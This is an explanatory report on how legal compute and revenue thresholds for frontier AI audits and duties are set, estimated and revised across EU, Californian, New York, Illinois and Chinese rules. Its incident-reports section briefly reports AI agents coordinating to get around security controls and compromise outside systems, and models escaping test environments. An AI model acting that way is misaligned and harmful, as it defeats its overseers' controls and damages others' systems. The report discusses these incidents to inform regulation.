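# Adjusting AI Audit and Compute Thresholds Over Time

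## What compute thresholds and AI audit duties are

A compute threshold is an amount of computation set by law. A developer that uses more than this amount to train an AI model takes on legal duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting dangerous incidents. An AI audit duty requires a developer to hire an independent auditor to check whether it has met such duties. An audit law must define which developers need an audit, and Illinois does this by combining a compute threshold with a revenue threshold.

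Compute thresholds are only a few years old. The first came in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on entering office, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, with a threshold one tenth as high. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. A second California bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted closely related laws.

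### Counting operations

An AI model consists largely of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts gradually as it processes training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The similar term FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, measures a chip's speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed.

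*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) converts FLOP into running time for a common chip, Nvidia's A100. The chip performs at most 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) would take about 53,000 chips running for a week, or 5,300 running for ten weeks. The American thresholds are ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP, so reaching them in ten weeks would take 53,000 chips. Real training runs need more chips or more time, because no large cluster keeps every chip at full speed. Engineers often write 10^26 as 1e26, and the New York bill prints it as "10º26".

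The compute total also depends on which activities count toward it. Developers pre-train a model on a huge body of general data, then refine it by fine-tuning on narrower data or by reinforcement learning, which rewards or penalizes the model's outputs. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training. Fine-tuning usually added only about 1 percent at the time, and many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so a wider count would require constant re-measuring. Legislators nevertheless chose a wider count, with a recital of the EU Act including fine-tuning and synthetic data generation, and the state laws including reinforcement learning.

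### Why legislators chose compute

The case for using compute starts from scaling laws, the observed pattern that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors. Models with smaller errors have tended to be more capable at practical tasks, and more capable models have tended to have more potential for harm. Heim and Koessler acknowledged that none of these three correlations is perfect, and that compute is therefore "a very crude proxy for risk".

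They used compute anyway, mostly for practical reasons. A regulator wants to know which models a rule covers before those models exist, while there is still time to protect them from theft. A developer can estimate training compute in advance from the planned size of the model and its data, and will do so for its own budget because chips are expensive. Nobody can estimate a model's dangerous abilities that early with comparable confidence. Compute is also a single number that outsiders can check, since a company renting out chips can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model. Using less compute to stay under the threshold produces a weaker model if the methods are the same, whereas a developer might hold down the score on a particular benchmark without giving up much real ability.

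Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million, assuming an optimistic 2024 rental price. A high enough threshold therefore leaves out university groups and most small firms.

They therefore concluded that the threshold should serve only as an "initial filter". Crossing it should bring a model to the regulator's attention and oblige the developer to study the risks, but closer tests should determine what the developer must do about them. EU law already used a threshold this way for online platforms, where 45 million monthly users trigger a duty to assess systemic risks. The general principle was that a crude measure should trigger light duties and a precise one may trigger heavy duties, with an exception for thresholds so high that they affect only a few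 rich companies. An annual audit is a fairly heavy duty to attach to a crude measure, but Illinois can defend it under that exception because its revenue threshold limits the audit to companies that can afford one.

In 2024 Hooker challenged even this limited role, questioning whether compute tracks risk well at all and warning that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that the link between compute and risk would probably weaken gradually. It has weakened since, which adds to the case for revising the thresholds or pairing compute with other measures.

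### The current lines

The table shows the thresholds in force or adopted as of December 2026. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 but left the 10^25 figure unchanged, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The state figures match the statutory language in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York's start date comes from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert by the law firm Wiley.

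| Law | Compute line | Main duties above it | Added duties above $500 million revenue | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | No revenue line | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents within 15 days | Publish and follow a safety framework | January 2026 |
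| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents within 72 hours | Publish and follow a safety framework, file a disclosure statement | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents within 72 hours | File a disclosure statement, publish and follow a safety framework, undergo an annual independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |

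The state rows are nearly identical because the laws follow a common template that began in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), which describes the audit as the most notable Illinois addition.

In all three states, the revenue threshold applies to gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, including that of affiliates. A start-up could therefore use investors' money to train a model above 10^26 FLOP and still have only the lighter duties because its revenue is too low. The main civil penalties in New York and Illinois, up to $1 million for a first violation, also apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

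The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which places it in the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant effect on the EU market, through their reach or through harm to, for example, public health or security. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no such risk, and the Commission can place a model in the class even if it falls below the threshold. The US state laws allow neither exception. They make the threshold part of the definition of a "frontier model", so they don't cover models below it.

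### Audits, evaluations and self-reports

Most of the duties in the table are forms of self-reporting. The developer writes a safety framework, which explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and summarises its assessments when it releases a model. The states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. The developer also reports its own critical incidents, and the states differ most on this duty. Illinois and New York allow 72 hours and California allows 15 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast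 for detailed rules. The weakness of compulsory transparency is that the authorities learn mainly what the developer has noticed and written down, though all three states prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as how far it gets when asked to plan a cyberattack. The EU Act requires providers of models above the threshold to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. California asks large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but does not require them to use any.

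An audit examines the developer. The Illinois auditor will assess the company's internal controls and judge whether it has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. The auditor need not test a model. A company with an undemanding framework could follow it and receive a clean report. An audit can show that a company broke its commitments, but finding out what a model can do still requires an evaluation.

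Skadden identifies Illinois as the first state to mandate such audits. An earlier draft of California's SB 53, analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would have required audits from 2030, a delay meant to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has no audit requirement.

### How a line gets revised

Every number in the table is fixed, but the frontier (the most advanced models at a given time) keeps advancing. Adjusting a threshold to keep up involves a five-step cycle that can stall at any step.

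A threshold or its revision depends on an indicator, which is a quantity such as compute, revenue or a test score. Someone must first measure the indicator and then publish the result. For compute, the developer has the exact figure, but outsiders usually have to estimate it. The data lag is the time between an event, such as a training run, and a usable public figure about it.

Next, an official compares the published figure with a trigger, a condition that starts a review or a change once the indicator meets it. A trigger can be exact, such as a count of models above the threshold, or loose, as in the EU Act, which requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. An update rule, which may be a formula or a procedure, then determines the new threshold.

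The fourth step is the legal change. In the EU, the Commission can make this change through a delegated act, a measure that amends details of a law unless Parliament or the Council objects. In California, the legislature has to make the change itself, after yearly advice from a state department. The update lag is the time from the publication of the figure to the day the revised requirement takes effect.

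Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can use these enforcement powers only when it can tell which providers have crossed the compute threshold.

The cycle has already stalled partway in the EU. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the 10^25 threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The evidence was public and the legal power existed, but the loose trigger for an update, "when necessary", left the timing to the Commission.

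### Two kinds of error

An outdated threshold can cover models that pose little risk, which lawyers call overinclusion, and can miss models that pose a great deal of risk, which they call underinclusion.

The EU's threshold is becoming overinclusive. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market with officially reported training compute above 10^25 FLOP, and a few more that were estimated to exceed it. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier is a factor of ten below it after 20 months. Developers well behind the leaders then owe the same evaluations and risk assessments as the leaders, and the regulator has to spread its staff across all of them.

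Thresholds become underinclusive as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that equates algorithmic progress with a doubling of training compute every nine months. If that rate held, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in two and a half years, far below the state thresholds. California's legislature anticipated this problem in SB 53, which includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may need further legislation.

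A fixed compute threshold can cover harmless models while missing dangerous ones that were trained efficiently, and correcting either error by moving the threshold worsens the other. If the main concern is the unknown abilities of the newest models, the threshold should rise with the frontier. But if the main concern is a particular ability, such as helping a novice make a pathogen, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to train, even though this brings in more and smaller developers. The statutes lean toward the first view. The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and California's yearly review is meant to keep the definition on models "at the frontier".

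The errors also differ in how soon anyone notices them. Companies that face needless paperwork will complain. A dangerous model below the threshold may go unnoticed until it does harm, because its developer doesn't have to file anything. California and Illinois encourage but do not require incident reports about such models.

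## The indicators a threshold can be tied to

An indicator makes a good first filter if it is available early, outsiders can check it, and it rises with the danger a model poses. No single indicator does well on all three. Training compute is available early and fairly easy to check. Benchmark scores are more informative about what a model can do, but they are available later.

| Indicator | Who produces it | When it becomes available | Can outsiders check it? | What it misses |
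|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers, cloud providers, outside estimators | Planned total before training | Partly, from chip use or from model size and data | Better methods, help from other models, tools added after training |
| Research spending | Developers | Budget in advance, accounts afterwards | Only with access to the accounts | Capable models trained cheaply |
| Revenue | Developers | After the financial year ends | Yes, if the company publishes audited accounts | Strong developers with few sales |
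| Parameter count | Developers | Before training | Easily for published models, hardly for others | The amount of training, and how much of the model runs at once |
| Benchmark scores and indices | Developers and independent testers | After training, often after release | Yes, if testers have access | Abilities that the tests don't cover |
| Number of users | Developers | After release | Only roughly | Models that a company uses internally |
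| Incident reports | Mostly developers | After something has gone wrong | Rarely, since reports are often confidential | Incidents that nobody notices or reports |

### Two ways to estimate training compute

A developer can record how many operations its chips perform, but everyone else has to estimate the number. Two estimation methods are in general use, although Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that there was no standardized way to measure training compute.

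The first method uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token in training, each parameter takes part in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the American one.

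The second method uses the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it sustains in practice. Meta reported about 30.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 for the same model, at a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, the formula gives about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 15 percent more than the first method. Some of this gap is expected, because chip-hours can include interrupted work and the first method ignores some smaller operations.

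The two methods agree well when a developer publishes the inputs. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, providers' estimates should be accurate to within 30 percent. But most leading developers no longer publish the size of their models or the amount of data, so outsiders have to guess from prices, speed and reports of chip purchases. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a large public database of AI models, treats even its "confident" estimates as accurate only to within a factor of about three, and its weaker ones to within a factor of ten or thirty. If the best estimate for a model is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a factor of three either way covers everything from 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26. An outsider could be fairly sure that the model exceeds the EU threshold but could not tell whether it exceeds the American one.

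Public estimates can also differ from the legal total because they include different kinds of compute. Epoch AI counts pre-training and post-training (the refinement that follows it) but not the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the EU count includes. For phi-4, a small Microsoft model, generating synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget.

### Why compute is a weaker guide than it was

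When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute, and more of it reliably produced a stronger model. In a joint 2025 essay, writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind argued that this link was breaking down, partly because pre-training algorithms had improved. If that were the only change, they wrote, policymakers could deal with it by updating the threshold from time to time. The harder problem is that developers now get much of a model's ability from other stages, and nobody has a good estimate of how much ability each stage adds per operation.

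Reinforcement learning is the clearest case. Developers use it to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The essay compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that Epoch believes OpenAI built on top of it. The score on a test of graduate-level science questions rose from 48 to 77 percent, and the score on hard mathematics problems from 50 to 95 percent. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, though this is a guess, and part of the gain came from o1 spending longer on each answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the effect of training more directly. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

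The state laws count reinforcement learning compute, but they give every operation the same weight, however much ability it adds. Heim and Koessler anticipated some of this in 2024, citing research that refinements after pre-training could be worth up to 5 to 20 times as much training compute. They suggested setting thresholds about a factor of ten lower as a buffer. They also expected these refinements to improve only gradually and not to let a model skip several generations of compute growth. That expectation looks weaker now, since Epoch estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year.

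Distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", creates a different gap. Rules typically count only the compute used to train the student, even though the student depends on the teacher's training. The student acquires much of the teacher's ability with little training compute of its own. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Meta used distillation for the smaller Llama 4 models, and the method is now common among leading developers because small models are cheaper to run. Reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, can also take a lot of compute that the rules leave out.

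New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models to close the distillation gap, but amendments in March 2026 replaced that language with California's, which leaves the gap open, according to Maldonado in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Maldonado adds that developers can also shrink a finished model and keep much of its behaviour, for example by storing its parameters less precisely or removing some of them.

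Finally, no measure of training compute can capture the ability a model gains from how it is run. A reasoning model can perform more operations on a hard question, and a developer can connect it to a web browser, a code editor or other software. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, makes a general model a much stronger programmer without further training.

### Anthropic's disclosure

In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Claude models were among the most capable in the world in 2026. If the statement is right, the definition of a "frontier model" in California, New York and Illinois excludes most of the models a leading developer released that year. Anthropic would not have to report on each of those models, although it would still have the duties of a large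 developer if it had trained one model above the threshold.

The statement is hard to use as data. McCandlish did not give a total for any model, name the exceptions, or explain the accounting method, which could determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model is below the threshold if only pre-training counts, but above it if both count, as the state laws require. A small model that learned from a very large teacher could also fall on either side, depending on whether the teacher's compute is counted. Anthropic has also proposed lowering the threshold, so it had a reason to draw attention to what the current one misses.

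Even so, the statement fits the pattern Epoch warned about in its essay, in which efficient training produces very capable models below the threshold. Maldonado reports that xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP, in February 2025, and that Epoch projects roughly 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Maldonado concludes that a definition meant for a handful of systems will soon cover hundreds. If other leading developers train as Anthropic says it does, the number will rise more slowly than Epoch projects, and the threshold will be a poorer guide to which models are the strongest.

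### Research spending and revenue

Training cost is roughly training compute multiplied by the price of compute. Under California's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted separately only if the fine-tuning exceeded a compute threshold and cost more than $10 million. The developer would have had to assess that cost using the average market price of cloud computing. New York's Act had a similar floor of $100 million in compute cost until the March 2026 amendments removed it.

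A threshold set in dollars rises in FLOP terms without being amended, because the same money buys more operations as chips improve. This suits a legislature that wants the threshold to follow the frontier, but not one concerned about models that reach a fixed level of ability.

Total research spending is a broader measure than the cost of one training run. SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, applies to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and has trained at least one model above 10^25 FLOP (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). The spending includes both computing and staff pay, so it covers much of what a single model's compute count leaves out, such as failed experiments, teacher models, reward models and AI agents that do research. A company can't lower its total by splitting the work among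 several models. But a regulator can't tell from the total which of the company's models needs attention, and someone has to decide which salaries and chips belong to "frontier" research. Outsiders can't check those decisions from published accounts.

Revenue is easier to verify and shows whether a company can afford an audit, but it is a poor measure of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts wrote at the governor's request, advised against generic developer-level tests and against relying on compute alone. Drafters have nevertheless kept adding tests of company size. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists a valuation above $10 billion, $1 billion in capital raised for AI, $500 million in yearly research spending, $500 million in yearly AI revenue and 500 employees in AI work, alongside the familiar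 10^26 FLOP. Such a list is harder to evade than a single test, but a large firm with a modest AI product could meet several of the items.

### Parameter count and China's draft export rules

A developer chooses the number of parameters before training starts, and anyone can count them once the model is public. But the number is a poor guide to how much compute the training used. Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model processes each token, so the compute formula uses only the active parameters. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has about 1 trillion parameters, of which about 32 billion are active at a time, and was trained on about 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2 has more than twice as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B but used less than a tenth of the compute.

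China has nevertheless proposed a parameter test. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology jointly published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts, in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48). The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment. Exporters of the listed technologies have had to register in advance since the day of the announcement, before the catalogue itself changed.

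Under the draft, a model counts as large if it meets any one of several tests. One test is 10^26 FLOP of training compute, the same figure as in the American state laws. Another is 2 trillion parameters, and exports of models above that size would be restricted, according to Caixin's article on the 40 technologies, *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). A very large mixture-of-experts model trained with relatively little compute could therefore fall below the compute threshold but still meet the parameter test.

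The rule's purpose helps to explain the choice of parameter count. Unlike an audit law, an export rule controls the transfer of a finished model, and the number of parameters is a property of the file that changes hands. China's Ministry of Commerce explained in its published answers to reporters, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), that installing a restricted model abroad would count as an export, while letting foreign customers use it over the internet would not. Models that are already open are exempt, and developers who release new ones openly would get automatic permits. The ministry also promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, which would move the restrictions upward with the frontier.

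### Benchmark scores and the Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that different models can attempt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that benchmark results are more closely related to risk than operation counts are. Heim and Koessler agreed but listed several obstacles besides the late arrival of scores. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly alter a score, and a failed test doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability. A developer can also choose which tests to run.

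Individual benchmarks also become less useful once the best models answer nearly every question correctly. Scores can't rise much further, so a threshold tied to them no longer separates one model from another.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get around this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and predicts the score as:

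expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D should score 50 percent, rising toward 100 percent as its capability increases. Epoch finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the fit puts results from old, easy benchmarks and new, hard ones on a common scale. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores on that scale are meaningful.

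Epoch's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put the index's record score at 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, up from 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A regulator could use these scores to measure how far a model is behind the leaders. At that pace, a model 14 points below the record is about a year behind, however much compute its developer used, so a threshold tied to the index would cover the efficient models that a compute threshold misses.

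The index measures general ability, so two models with the same score may still differ greatly in what they know about pathogens or computer security. Models with similar scores can also differ in general ability. Epoch reported in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2 on the index but scored 17 points lower when Epoch's staff graded both models on tasks from their own work. The index also depends on a private group that chooses the benchmarks and needs access to the models, so a model that a company uses only internally may never get a score. For now, the index is better suited to showing that a compute threshold has drifted than to deciding whether a particular company must hire an auditor.

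Maldonado wants Congress to go further and have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, write a definition based on the abilities relevant to catastrophic risk. The office would have to build tests for those abilities and keep replacing them as models improve.

Effective compute is a compromise between the two kinds of indicator. It expresses a model's performance as the amount of training compute that an older method would have needed to match it. If a new model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train but performs as well as an older design would have with 10^26 FLOP, its effective compute is 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler point out that the result depends on which test is used to compare performance, and that researchers don't agree on one. Using effective compute therefore still requires choosing a benchmark, though the choice is less visible.

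### Number of users

User numbers measure how many people a fault could reach. The EU already uses them as a secondary indicator. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists criteria for placing a model in the systemic-risk class, including the number of registered end users and the model's impact on the market, which is presumed to be high once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission can use these criteria to place a popular model in that class even if it took little compute to train.

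A model's users can be counted only after its release, and the developer does the counting. The number of users also doesn't matter for some of the worst risks, since a single user would be enough for an attack with a biological weapon. Heim and Koessler recommend user numbers only in combination with compute, so that the most widely used models aren't overlooked.

### Incident reports

Incident reports record harm or near misses directly, while every other indicator in the table is a proxy for harm. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) requires these reports, based partly on a finding that they help the government respond if dangerous abilities emerge. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes the lawyer Goli Mahdavi on an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which hundreds of AI agents coordinated, got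 around security controls and compromised outside systems. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) mentions dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from test environments, and recommends that the state expand incident reporting.

A count of incidents would still make a bad threshold. A company that monitors its models closely will find and report more incidents than a careless one, so a rule that added duties as the count rose would punish careful monitoring. Outsiders also can't check the count, because the California Legislature's *CA SB53* exempts incident reports from the state's public-records law. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study of how to carry out SB 53, lists getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's remaining tasks.

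Incident reports are more useful for testing whether a threshold is set at the right level. A serious incident with a model below 10^26 FLOP would be direct evidence that the threshold is too high. But such evidence will be scarce while reporting below the threshold remains voluntary.

### The case for keeping compute

Defenders of compute thresholds concede most of these criticisms but argue that every other first filter is worse. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, argues that testing every new model for dangerous abilities, rather than relying on compute as a proxy, would mean thousands of costly evaluations of harmless models, which start-ups could not afford. Regulators therefore need a cheap measure to choose which models to test. User numbers, demonstrated impact and money spent track performance even less well than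 compute does, and many such measures are available only after release, when the damage may already have happened.

The point about timing holds up well, since compute, parameter count and planned spending are the only indicators in the table available before training. Transformer's point about performance is now less certain. It wrote in 2024 that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute, but McCandlish's statement casts doubt on whether that is still true. The article did allow for change, suggesting that legislators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or even for running the model.

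Epoch AI and its co-writers from Google DeepMind criticize compute thresholds but reach a similar position. They still value compute for its practical advantages, such as figures that can be compared between companies, and they expect the most advanced abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute. They want better research on how each kind of compute adds to ability, and they suggest combining compute with evaluations or regulating whole organizations. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to use alongside compute.

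How a law joins its tests matters as much as which tests it picks. Illinois uses "and", requiring an audit only from developers that exceed both 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue. This narrows the group of companies the law covers and protects small firms. China's draft uses "or", which widens the group and catches models that a single test would miss. Some versions of SB 1047 did the same, covering models that exceeded a compute or cost threshold or matched the abilities of models that did. Adding a revenue test with "and" therefore doesn't help a law cover models trained efficiently enough to stay below its compute threshold. A company that earned billions of dollars but trained all its models below 10^26 FLOP would not need an audit under the Illinois law.

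## Rules for moving a threshold

Once legislators have chosen an indicator, they need a rule for updating the threshold. Heim and Koessler describe two broad approaches. A law can state a number and leave a regulator to revise it, or it can state a formula, such as one tenth of the largest training run to date, so that the threshold changes automatically when the data change. Heim and Koessler would let regulators override even a formula, because it can't account for new findings about which models are dangerous.

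### Six rules applied to the same models

Suppose six developers each release one model in year 1, with training compute of 0.5, 1.2, 2, 4, 8 and 20 × 10^25 FLOP. In year 2 each developer releases a successor trained with three times as much compute, giving 1.5, 3.6, 6, 12, 24 and 60 × 10^25. The table applies six update rules to these models, with two versions of the fixed number. T(t) is the threshold t years after the law starts, so T(0) applies in year 1 and T(1) in year 2. Thresholds are in units of 10^25 FLOP, and the law covers a model at or above the threshold.

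| Rule | Formula | Year 1 threshold | Models covered | Year 2 threshold | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number (10^25) | T(t) = T(0) | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Fixed number (10^26) | T(t) = T(0) | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Scheduled rise | T(t) = T(0) × g^t, with g = 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Frontier-relative | T(t) = f × largest run to date, with f = 0.1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Coverage target | T(t) = compute of the Nth-largest new model, with N = 3 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
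| Capability-anchored | T(t) = T(0) / a^t, with a = 3 | 1 | 5 | 0.33 | 6 |
| Guided discretion | T(t) = guide × official's adjustment | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A fixed threshold gives developers the most certainty, because a company planning a training run two years ahead knows whether the law will apply. But the threshold covers more models over time, even if no developer catches up with another. In the example, the 10^26 threshold covers one model in year 1 and three in year 2 because every developer trains a bigger model.

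A scheduled rise keeps that certainty and holds coverage steady, if legislators guess the growth rate correctly. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimates that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. If a law assumed threefold growth and the true rate stayed at 4.4, the ratio of the largest training run to the threshold would grow nearly sevenfold in five years. If growth stopped instead, a threshold rising threefold a year from one tenth of the largest run would pass it in a little over two years, after which the law would cover nobody.

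Indexing a threshold to inflation is a scheduled rise with a much smaller growth rate, g. It suits thresholds set in dollars, and California's vetoed SB 1047 would have adjusted its cost figures this way. It would do almost nothing to help a threshold set in FLOP keep up with training compute, which has been quadrupling about every year. At 3 percent inflation, prices take about 47 years to quadruple.

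The frontier-relative rule doesn't require a guess about growth, because the threshold moves with the largest training run. In the example, it covers four models in both years. One of the four is exactly at the threshold each year, so the rule would cover only three if the law used "greater than", as the state laws do, instead of "at or above".

A bigger weakness of tying the threshold to the largest training run is that one run sets it for everyone. Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, with numerical estimates for 25 of them. The largest is Grok-3, at about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a threshold at one tenth of the largest run would cover six of the 25. Without Grok-3, the largest would be Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold would fall to 1.5 × 10^25 and cover 18 of the remaining 24. A single run at xAI would thus exempt 13 models, most of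 them made by other companies. Tying the threshold to the third-largest run would make it much steadier, since removing Grok-3 lowers the compute of the third-largest run only from 6.4 × 10^25 to 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

With a coverage target, the regulator decides how many models to cover and sets the threshold to match. Epoch AI uses such a rule in its research, which defines a "frontier" model as one that ranked among the top ten by training compute when it came out. A legislature could base the number on the supply of auditors. The drawback is that a developer can't tell in advance whether the law will apply, because that depends on what its rivals train. One company can also take several of the places. OpenAI made eight of the 33 models on Epoch's list, so a law meant to cover a given number of companies should rank developers by their largest model.

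The capability-anchored rule tries to keep the threshold at the same level of ability, which means holding it constant in effective compute:

effective compute = training compute × a^t

Here a is the yearly gain from better algorithms, so the regulator has to divide the actual threshold by a each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares this to adjusting for inflation, with a threshold stated as "10^25 FLOP at the 2023 level" just as a price is stated in 2023 dollars. It warns that such an index would miss changes in risk unrelated to algorithms, such as better protective measures.

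The example contains only six models, so it understates how widely this rule would apply. At the nine-month doubling rate that the article cites, a is about 2.5, and a threshold that starts at 10^25 would fall to 10^23 in five years. Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models above 10^23 by May 2025, so the rule could soon cover hundreds of small developers.

Under guided discretion, a formula produces a published guide and an official decides how far to follow it. In the last row of the table, the guide is one tenth of the largest run. The official follows it in year 1 but sets the threshold at half the guide in year 2, perhaps because of a worrying test result, and so covers five models instead of four. Of the six rules, only this one can respond to evidence about harm, but it also lets the official ignore the guide.

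### The case for raising the threshold and the case for lowering it

Growth in training runs is a reason to raise the threshold, while algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, a frontier-relative threshold also rises fourfold. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 2.5 a year, a capability-anchored threshold falls by the same factor. Two thresholds that start at the same value would differ by a factor of ten after one year and a hundred after two. Regulators can correct a poor starting value later, but they have to decide whether the threshold should rise or fall.

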